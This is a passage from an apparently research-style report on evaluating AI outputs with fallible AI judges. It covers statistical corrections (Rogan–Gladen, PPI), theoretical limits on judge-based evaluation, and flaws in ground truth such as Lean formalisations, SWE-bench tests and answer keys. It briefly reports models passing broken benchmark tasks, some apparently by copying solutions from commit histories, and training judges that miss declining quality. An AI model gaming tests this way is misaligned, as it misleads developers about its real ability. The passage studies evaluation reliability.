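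The remedy with the best evidence under continued training is to keep a separate measure of quality out of training and use it to decide when to stop. Both rubric studies held back stronger judges, but only to track quality, not to decide when to stop. In each study, the held-back judges' scores showed roughly where quality had peaked, while the training judge's score gave no sign of a problem. Using the held-back scores to choose the best of 30 saved versions of a model would also select for the held-back judge's errors, but much more weakly than hundreds of training steps would. The larger risk is that the held-back judge shares the training judge's errors and misses the decline.

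Held-back reference answers avoid that risk. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers. Stopping training when accuracy on those problems peaked gave close to the best performance on every other test set. They also found that training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three passes through the data. Even at its peak on the full set, however, the self-trained model had reached only about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on the true answers, and that model was still slowly improving.

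## What statistics can recover from a fallible judge

A judge that makes mistakes at a consistent rate can still produce an accurate overall score if someone measures its error rates and corrects for them. Epidemiologists have long done this with blood tests that miss some infections and falsely detect others. These methods estimate a candidate's overall accuracy or the gap between two candidates, but they don't identify which verdicts are wrong.

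Most of these methods need some *true labels*, verdicts that the developer can treat as correct, usually because careful people gave them. True labels are expensive, so an AI judge is useful here to the extent that it reduces the number needed.

### Correcting the pass rate

A judge passes the right answers that it recognises and the wrong answers that it misses, so

pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

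Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and a candidate is right half the time. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 47.5 of the 50 right ones and 20 of the 50 wrong ones, a pass rate of 67.5%. Rogan and Gladen published the way back from the pass rate to the truth in 1978, for medical screening:

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

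Here that is (0.675 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.275 / 0.55 = 50%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this formula for AI judges and shows that the same judge can overstate one candidate's accuracy and understate another's. The judge in the example overstates the accuracy of any candidate that is right less than 89% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones. For the fire-safety judge, which rejected nearly all wrong answers, the crossover is at about 18%, so its total was too low for a candidate that was right 72% of the time.

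The denominator, Youden's J, is the number of points the pass rate moves when true accuracy moves by one point. Dividing by J undoes the shrinkage but also magnifies any error in the other numbers. A similar correction repaired the Singapore judges' totals. Their J was about 0.2, so a one-point error in the pass rate would become an error of about five points in the corrected score. A judge that grades at random has a J of zero, so the formula would divide by zero and give no answer.

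The developer also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled answers. Say people label 200 answers, half of them right, and the judge in the example grades another 10,000. The corrected accuracy is then uncertain by almost ten percentage points in either direction, mostly because the developer estimates specificity from only 100 wrong answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then collecting more of whichever kind of answer contributes more to the uncertainty. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that passes half of all answers, the developer following their rule would label about 1.7 wrong answers for each right one.

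A test of the correction used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels. The correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish similar models.

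A developer with 200 labels could also ignore the judge and count how many of the 200 answers were right. In the example, that gives an uncertainty of about seven points, so using the judge made the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity improves on the labels alone only if both are above about 85%, and then only if the candidate's accuracy is not too high or too low. When both are 90%, the candidate's accuracy has to be between 17% and 83%. In a poster for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they report that none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena was good enough yet, although the stronger ones came closer.

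### Many verdicts and a few labels

The Rogan–Gladen formula wastes information. It uses the 200 labels only to learn about the judge and ignores what they show directly about the candidate. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels to measure the judge's bias on this particular candidate:

accuracy = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − (judge's pass rate on the labelled answers − true accuracy on the labelled answers)

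Suppose the judge passes 67.5% of the 10,000 unlabelled answers. On the 200 labelled ones, it passes 70%, while people find 52% correct. The judge therefore overstates the share of correct answers by about 18 points, and the corrected estimate is 67.5 − 18 = 49.5%. If the 200 answers happen to include more correct ones than usual, the judge's 70% and the human 52% both tend to be too high, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the sampling error.

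With a poor judge, subtracting its verdicts can add more noise than it removes. A refined version, PPI++, makes only part of the adjustment. It starts with the accuracy on the labelled answers and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's two pass rates. The fraction depends on how closely the verdicts follow the truth, and is about 0.6 here. For a useless judge, it would be zero, and the estimate would use only the labels.

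These are the results to expect from each method in the example, where the candidate's true accuracy is 50%:

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's raw pass rate** | 67.5% | ±0.9 points |
| **200 labels without the judge** | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| **Rogan–Gladen correction** | 50% | ±9.7 points |
| **PPI** | 50% | ±6.2 points |
| **PPI++** | 50% | ±5.6 points |

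The raw pass rate has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is the only estimate that is wrong on average. Grading more answers would shrink the margin further without bringing the estimate closer to 50%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when there are enough data and the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers to be graded. They also show that when verdicts are simply right or wrong, no method of this kind can be more precise than PPI++ with the best fraction.

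### When the labels come from somewhere else

Developers would like to label one set of answers and reuse it for every new model. Whether this works depends on how the new answers differ from the old ones.

PPI gives a wrong estimate if the candidate's accuracy on the labeled questions differs from its accuracy on the test questions. Suppose the labels come from an easier set, on which the candidate is right 80% of the time. The judge's errors nearly cancel out on that set, so it overstates accuracy by only four points. Subtracting four points from 67.5% gives 63.5%, well above the true 50%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 50%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

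The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a wrong estimate if the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes. Suppose a new candidate is also right half the time but writes more convincing wrong answers, and the judge's specificity falls from 60% to 40%. The pass rate rises to 77.5%. With the old specificity, the formula gives (0.775 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 68%, which overstates the new candidate's accuracy by 18 points.

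This is a realistic danger, since Claude Opus 5.5's specificity on the solar-cell questions varied greatly with the system that wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined how this problem affects a comparison between two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's. For example, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers, which is close to guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's.

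| Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen (true lead: +4.8 points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw verdicts** | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| **Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models** | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| **Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates** | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| **PPI++** | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake two to three times as large. The corrected 95% intervals excluded zero, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong result. Separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

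Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether it differs between models before sharing error rates. In biology, this check would have caught the problem. In maths, where the two models were almost equally accurate, it showed no clear difference, yet correcting with shared error rates still gave Qwen a lead of six to nine points. The check also requires labels for every model, so sharing error rates then saves much less labelling.

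### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

Even a judge with a high agreement rate needs statistical correction, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a judge is wrong about 10% of a candidate's answers and its errors all go in one direction, the candidate's score can be up to ten points too high or too low.

If two candidates have true accuracies of 70% and 75%, a judge that agrees with the truth on 90% of each candidate's answers could score the first at 80% and the second at 65%. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the candidates differ by more than twice the judge's disagreement rate, which is 20 points here. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so the judge would need an agreement rate of more than 99% to guarantee their order.

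That is the worst case, but there is a natural way for it to happen. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks two stronger candidates by comparing their answers with its own. Both candidates are right wherever the judge is right, and they also get some of the other 20 questions right:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer as the judge, both right** | 80 | 80 |
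| **Same answer as the judge, both wrong** | 15 | 5 |
| **Judge's score** | 95 | 85 |
| **True score** | 85 | 95 |

Candidate B loses a point each time it avoids one of the judge's mistakes, so the better candidate gets the lower score. Dorner and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, this reverses the order of any number of candidates. Real candidates don't improve on the judge everywhere, and they can be wrong in different ways when questions have more than two options. But the researchers cite evidence that better classifiers get right most of what worse ones get right.

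A test on less artificial data used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, to rank the top ten models from a public leaderboard. Llama was right on 79% of the questions. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one, though it wasn't reversed.

In another test, a judge whose answers were right only 60% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, ranked the models almost perfectly. Random errors shrink every candidate's lead by about the same proportion, so the ranking barely changes. But a real judge's errors are concentrated on the questions it finds hard, and those are the questions that separate it from stronger candidates.

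### Why a judge may only double the value of a label

Since raw verdicts can't guarantee the right order, a developer needs true labels, and the remaining question is how far a judge can stretch them. Dorner and colleagues' main theorem sets a limit when the candidate is at least as good at its task as the judge is at grading it. The argument goes as follows:

1. The developer has a random sample of answers with true labels, and as many verdicts from the judge as needed.
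2. The estimate must be unbiased, meaning correct on average whatever the judge's error rates are, and the method can use only the labels and verdicts.
3. Under these conditions, no method is more precise than PPI++. It makes each label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth.
4. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's accuracy, ρ² can't be more than ½.
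5. Each label is therefore worth at most 1 / (1 − ½) = 2 labels.

The fourth step does most of the work, and the formula for the correlation makes it easier to check:

ρ² = [accuracy / (1 − accuracy)] × (sensitivity − pass rate)² / [pass rate × (1 − pass rate)]

Suppose the candidate's accuracy and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are all 90%. The agreement rate is then also 90%, so the theorem applies. The judge passes 82% of the answers, and ρ² = 9 × 0.08² / (0.82 × 0.18) = 0.39. The judge's grades can therefore multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − 0.39) = 1.64. Even if the judge grades a million answers, combining its grades with 1,000 labels gives an estimate no more precise than 1,640 labels would give alone.

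The gain is small for such an accurate judge because half of its rejections are mistakes. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right, and the judge rejects 90 of them. It also rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers. When a candidate is this good, it gives so few wrong answers that even a small error rate on the right ones can produce as many mistaken rejections as correct ones.

Measuring this candidate's accuracy to within one point takes about 3,460 labels without the judge and at least 2,110 with it. At the $9.17 per answer that the Rwandan doctors received, the judge would save at most about $12,400 out of $31,700. That saving is worthwhile, but the judge is far from replacing the doctors, who would still have to label more than 2,000 answers.

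Many judges would reduce the number of labels needed by less. If the candidate is right on every question that the judge would answer correctly, as in the reversed ranking, each label used with the judge is at most as informative as 1.125 labels without it. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth adds nothing, even if its agreement rate is high.

Dorner and colleagues used existing test results to calculate the largest possible gains. On MMLU, a label was worth less than two labels, often much less, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' votes as the truth, its value came close to two for some models but never reached it. Its value also stayed below two on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even when the strongest model compared judged the weakest. The researchers report that in earlier studies,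 PPI rarely made a label worth more than 1.5 labels.

In the multiple-choice experiments, the researchers compared the judge's own answers with the candidate's instead of asking it to grade them. This is probably less informative than showing a capable judge the candidate's reasoning. The theorem covers any right-or-wrong verdict, however the judge reaches it. It also applies to people, so crowd workers whose agreement with experts is no higher than the candidate's accuracy face the same limit.

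### When a judge can save more

The theorem requires the judge's agreement rate to be no higher than the candidate's accuracy. Dorner and colleagues name several situations in which this condition fails. The candidate may be a weaker model that a developer wants to use because it is cheap. There may be plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Most importantly, judging may be much easier than answering, as when a judge can check a solution by multiplying two numbers.

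The limit rises gradually as the judge becomes more accurate relative to the candidate. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, a label used with PPI++ can be worth up to four labels used without it, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. Having the judge output a probability instead of a verdict also helps somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, this raised the value of a label to slightly above two for a model only five points less accurate than the judge, but the value stayed below two for the leading models.

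Giving the judge a reference answer is the most practical way to make its task easier. The same formula can be applied to the solar-cell results. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the question and the candidate's answer, each true label combined with its verdicts was as useful as about 1.45 true labels alone. When it also saw the computed answer, each was as useful as more than 25. The theorem doesn't apply in either case, because the candidates were right only about a fifth of the time. The first figure therefore shows that the saving in labels can be small even outside the theorem's conditions.

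Reference answers also take expert time, but they can be reused for every later candidate, whereas PPI needs true labels for the answers of the candidate being tested.

Choosing which answers to label can also save work, and one way to do this is to divide the questions into groups and correct the judge's scores separately for each group. When Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects and had Claude judge the weaker GPT-4, a label combined with the judge's scores was worth more than two labels alone in only six subjects. When GPT-4 judged Claude, a label was worth less than two in every subject.

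### Accepting a little bias

The theorem also does not rule out methods that accept some bias in return for an estimate that varies less. This tradeoff can be worthwhile with only a few dozen labels, because an unbiased method may be right on average and still far off in any single test.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method. Like some earlier methods, it looks for the combination of candidate accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that best explains all the labels and verdicts together. When labels are scarce, this search can produce implausible error rates, so the researchers restrict it to a range that the labelled answers support.

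Suppose the judge rejected 17 of 20 answers that people had labelled wrong. Its specificity on the sample is 85%, but 20 answers are too few to estimate it precisely. By default, the method keeps its final estimate inside a 75% interval, here about 72% to 91%. The interval narrows as labels accumulate. If the true specificity is outside the interval, which should happen fairly often, the estimate will be biased. Shen and colleagues accept this because a wider interval would steady the estimate less.

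The basic method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and sets separate limits for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both gains were largest when labels were scarce. A 30% reduction is roughly what a developer would get from 43% more labels, which is useful but doesn't remove the need for labels. The "bounds" in the title also come from true labels, so they don't guarantee a limit on how badly the judge might behave on a new candidate.

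### Consistency without truth

Someone with no true labels can still check whether a judge is consistent. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that consistency can reveal little about accuracy. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points. Zhu randomly chose which points each answer contained, and so knew the correct verdict on every point in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points were present.

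Zhu calculated KR-20, a statistic that examiners use to check whether the items on a test rank students consistently. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A developer who used KR-20 to measure a judge's reliability would have rated Haiku and a perfect judge as equally mediocre.

This happens because KR-20 depends on the answers as well as the judge. If all the answers are about equally good, the checklist has few differences to measure and KR-20 is low, whoever does the grading. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The near-perfect match on the real data was partly luck, since Haiku's errors came in clusters that happened to raise KR-20. This is also a reason to distrust the statistic, because some patterns of error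 can make a judge look more reliable.

Zhu points out that asking the same judge the same question several times measures only the randomness in how the model generates its verdict. Rewording the instructions shows whether the verdicts depend on the wording, but the judge can still make the same factual error under every wording.

Zhu learned much more from the correct verdicts. Haiku credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1% of those present, so it was clearly too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a developer could rewrite those five. The study used one model and a small set of artificial answers, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere, but the argument about what KR-20 measures doesn't depend on them.

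### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Comparing different judges provides more information than asking the same judge repeatedly. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several doctors from their conflicting records of the same patients, without knowing who was right. The idea is that accurate judges agree because there is only one correct answer, while inaccurate judges make different errors.

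Three judges are enough for a simple version. Assume that each judge is better than chance and errs equally often on right and wrong answers, and that the judges' errors are independent. Two judges with accuracies *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), or equivalently 2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose judges A and B agree on 58% of answers, and each agrees with C on 66%. The left-hand sides (2 × agreement rate − 1) are then 0.16, 0.32 and 0.32. For C, (2c − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so its accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 70% for A and B, and none of these calculations uses the correct answers.

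Now suppose the accuracies stay the same, but A and B tend to make the same mistakes. They are wrong together on 25 of 100 answers, where chance would produce only nine, and they agree on 90%. The calculation can't tell this agreement from accuracy:

| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if A and B share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| **Judge B** | 70% | 70% | 95% |
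| **Judge C** | 90% | 90% | 68% |

The best judge now looks like the worst, because it disagrees with two judges that make the same mistakes. AI judges' errors are strongly correlated, so this is a serious problem for any ranking of judges based on agreement alone.

Hui and Walter (1980) found that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations. As *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains, the method makes three assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors are independent. For AI judges, the "populations" could be two sets of questions, one easier than the other. The chance that both judges pass an answer from a set on which the candidate's accuracy is p is then

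Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p),

where Se and Sp are each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Similar formulas cover the other combinations of verdicts. Each set provides three independent proportions, making six in total, which is just enough to find the two accuracies, two sensitivities and two specificities.

The assumptions are hard to satisfy together when the tests are AI judges. The two sets need to differ in difficulty so that the candidate's accuracy differs between them, but judges usually make more mistakes on harder questions, which violates the second assumption. Both judges also tend to be wrong together on harder questions, which violates the third.

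Medical researchers also cannot always assume that tests make independent errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that two tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or may both miss mild cases. Two language models may share errors in a similar way if they learned from much the same text and both struggle with difficult questions. Statistical models can allow for shared errors, but someone has to decide which tests might share them.

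Even so, a flawed estimate can be better than trusting one test completely. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming that the tests' errors were independent biased the estimates, but treating an imperfect test as the truth was much worse. The advantage may be smaller for AI judges if their errors overlap more than those of the simulated tests did.

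Agreement also helps find obvious faults before experts spend time on grading. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five AI judges of a model that coaches dental hygiene students. The comparison exposed answers that had been cut off partway and one judge that reported false statements that no other judge reported. Without expert grading, nobody can tell whether that judge imagined the errors or was the only one to catch them. DeShong and colleagues therefore treat their method as a way to choose which judges experts should validate.

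A small number of true labels can correct much of this problem. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a study of tests for tuberculosis in cattle, recommends starting with a pilot in which the true status of each animal is known, then using the results to improve the estimates from a larger study in which it is not. Such a pilot can improve precision even if its "gold standard" is imperfect, according to the study. In the example of the three judges, 50 labelled answers would be enough to expose the mistake, since A and B would get about 15 of them wrong instead of the two or three that their estimated accuracy implies.

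## Where ground truth comes from, and how it fails

Statistical corrections and most of the error rates in the earlier sections depend on true labels. These labels come from proof checkers, software tests, answer keys and documents. Each of these checks something narrower than whether an answer is correct, and someone has to decide whether it is the right thing to check. If they get that wrong, a judge that agrees perfectly with the labels will repeat the mistake.

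### What a machine-checked proof proves

Formal proof comes closest to certainty. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows. Nobody has to read the proof, however long it is, and the writer can't skip a step by calling it trivial.

But the program only checks the proof of the formal statement, which may not say what its author meant. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, says that for every whole number n above 1 there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

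4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z.

The Erdős–Straus conjecture is that for every whole number n above 1, the equation 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z has a solution in positive whole numbers. For n = 5, one solution is 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Nobody has proved the conjecture. If someone types the equation into Lean and declares all the numbers to be natural numbers, Lean rounds every division down, so 4/5 and 1/2 both become 0. For any n above 4, setting x, y and z to 2 then gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, and the three smaller cases are just as easy. Lean would accept this proof, but the real conjecture would still be open.

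A reviewer must know both the mathematics and Lean to catch such a mistake, but only needs to read the statement and its definitions. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test of 68 problems that relies on Lean. Fifty of the formal statements came from an existing Google project, and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch's staff found no errors in an initial review, but say they aren't Lean experts and that errors may exist.

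The same issue arises when a company announces new theorems. OpenAI helped to formalise AI-generated proofs in Lean for its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and it takes responsibility for their correctness. A reader who trusts Lean still has to compare each theorem in the manuscript with the one Lean checked.

Without a formal proof, someone has to read the argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers ten research-level problems and says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Epoch AI avoids this in another collection by including an open problem only if a program can verify the solution (*About FrontierMath*). This rule allows problems whose solution is something like a completed sudoku grid, but it excludes many whose solution is an argument.

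### Programs and their tests

Running a program against tests shows whether it does what the tests check. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, has 500 tasks taken from real software projects. The candidate gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the change fixes the problem without breaking anything else. Programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's solutions.

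OpenAI tried to remove bad tasks when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and the company kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) re-examined the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The review found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

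In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description left out. For example, one original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

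The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best published score was 80.9%. So most of the top-scoring model's failures could have come from flawed tasks.

Some models passed flawed tasks, which is suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. The release notes were probably in its training data.

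Because OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, it was likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. A model passes a lenient test even with a bad solution, so tasks with lenient tests would seldom be in the audit.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. This time the faults included tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models were passing 80.3% of all tasks. If only 70% are sound, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

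They may have done so through thin tests, by guessing unstated requirements or, worse, by copying the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A copied solution is correct and should pass the test, but passing doesn't show whether the model could have written the code itself.

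OpenAI's 30% is an estimate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of the whole set, found that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. The two figures are roughly compatible, because the audit's covers only ambiguous tasks and overly strict tests, while OpenAI's also includes tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

### Correct answers missing from the key

An answer key has a similar weakness when a question has several correct answers, or several ways to write one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured how often this matters. It used five AI systems' answers to factual questions, which had already been marked against lists of accepted answers in an existing dataset. Two people labelled 400 of these answers by looking up the facts themselves, without seeing the lists, and a third person settled their 44 disagreements.

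The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked as wrong were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked as correct were wrong. In an earlier sample, the causes of such errors included paraphrases, incomplete lists and partly wrong references.

An AI judge that sees only the list of accepted answers tends to mark a correct answer wrong if the list omits it. On 26 correct answers that had earlier been marked wrong, judges with only the list gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78.

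Feng and colleagues built a grader on this principle. It accepts an answer that matches the list, unless the answer also contains a serious error. Otherwise, it consults a short note based on Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias it towards supporting evidence. On new answers, this grader withheld 8% of the credit due to correct answers, compared with 20% for the best judge that saw only the list. But it also gave wrong answers 7% credit, compared with 3% for that judge. The new grader looks better overall for ranking models, but the stricter list-only judge might still be preferable for oversight, where the main danger is passing a wrong answer.

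An incomplete key can also distort decisions that don't involve ranking. Developers often choose between methods of estimating a model's confidence by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it isn't). Suppose a correct answer is missing from the key, and one method gives it 100% confidence while another gives it 72%. The true errors are 0 and 0.08, but because the key marks the answer wrong, they are recorded as 1 and 0.52, and the less confident method looks better.

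In a pilot with 141 answers, methods for estimating confidence that were chosen by exact matching looked much better than the models' own stated confidence, but were worse when judged against human labels. If a system had answered only when its confidence was at least 80%, the chosen methods would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than stated confidence would have, but only eight more wrong ones. The difference was much smaller on new questions and could have been due to chance.

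### What to show the judge

A document can help a judge find an error that it can't detect from the answer alone. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The candidate had three retrieved passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in any of its three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

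The study compared a source document with a reference answer as help for the judge. These are the balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity, with 0.5 as chance) on factual questions with one correct answer and on news summaries:

| What the judge saw besides the answer | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **No source or reference** | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| **Source text** | 0.852 | 0.769 |
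| **Reference answer** | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| **Both** | 0.903 | 0.618 |

On the factual questions, the reference helped the judge more than any other aid, but on the summaries it was useless by itself and harmful alongside the article. With the article alone, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. Adding a good reference summary raised this to 70%. The likely reason is that two good summaries include different facts, and the judge treats a sentence as unsupported if it isn't in the reference summary, even when the article supports it.

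The result for summaries comes from one dataset and one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The result for factual questions comes from an exploratory test, and part of the reference's advantage there arises because a correct answer repeats the reference. The judge caught 88% of wrong answers with the reference and 85% with the source, so the real difference is probably small.

Access to the source mattered more than the quality of the judge. On a separate set of 1,100 claims, three judges with very different prices scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. A judge doesn't need the whole document. On another test, the judge found almost as many errors with only the most relevant 11% of the source. But it does need the right document, because one belonging to a different question made it flag far more correct text as wrong.

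On the factual questions, the judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it was given the question and answer without a source, but 20% when it was given the answer alone. The question may have prompted the judge to recall its own answer and use that as a reference, but this explanation is uncertain because the prompts also differed in other ways.

A judge that lacks information does more damage when a candidate acts on its criticism. In one experiment, models wrote responses to detailed instructions, then revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without feedback raised the share from 84% to 87%. Hiding only the detailed requirements from the judge, which is more realistic than hiding the entire task, did nearly as much damage.

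A judge may override the reference it is given, as many did in Lee and colleagues' experiment with false references. The researchers tried to fix this by changing the prompt. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from 48.7 points to 34.1 on science questions with randomly chosen false references. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because it had more chances to bring up its own answer. When the false references were plausible, step-by-step reasoning helped slightly.

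The judges overruled the answer key most often on well-established facts, and seldom on facts that change quickly. This is sensible if the aim is to find the truth, because a key that contradicts a well-known fact is probably wrong. But it makes the judges unreliable at grading against the key, and a developer won't know whether a judge followed the key or overruled it unless the judge reports the conflict.

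### When the truth depends on the date

Judges can also trust a record too much. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an out-of-date document. It used internet technical standards, whose publisher records when each document was replaced and by which one. An answer that cites the 2001 version of a standard may be right for a question about 2003 and wrong for one about 2010, so changing only the date in the question was enough to produce both right and wrong answers.

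Four judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, with any mention of the replacement removed from the abstracts. When they also had a correct record of which documents had been replaced, each judge caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. A program that looks up each cited document in that record would have caught all 48, so the judges were no better than the program.

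The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, as might happen in a real archive. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught:

| What the judge saw besides both documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No record** | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| **Record says "in force"** | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| **Record says "no replacement recorded"** | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
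| **"In force", labelled as an unverified note** | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| **"In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete** | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record at all. Gemini could infer 23 of the 24 replacements from the documents, but it passed nearly all of those answers when the record listed the old document as current. The loss was almost as large when the record contained only the true statement that it listed no replacement.

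A warning restored most of the catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. When given the record without the warning, GPT-5.5 never wrongly claimed that a newer document had replaced an older one when it had only updated it. With the warning, GPT-5.5 made this mistake in 8 of 48 cases, as often as with no record. The judges seem to have gone back to relying on the documents alone instead of weighing them against the record.

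In another test, judges could report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, but the other three judges each did so for at most three. So Gemini had left some errors unreported because it had no way to report the conflict, and that option is easy to add.

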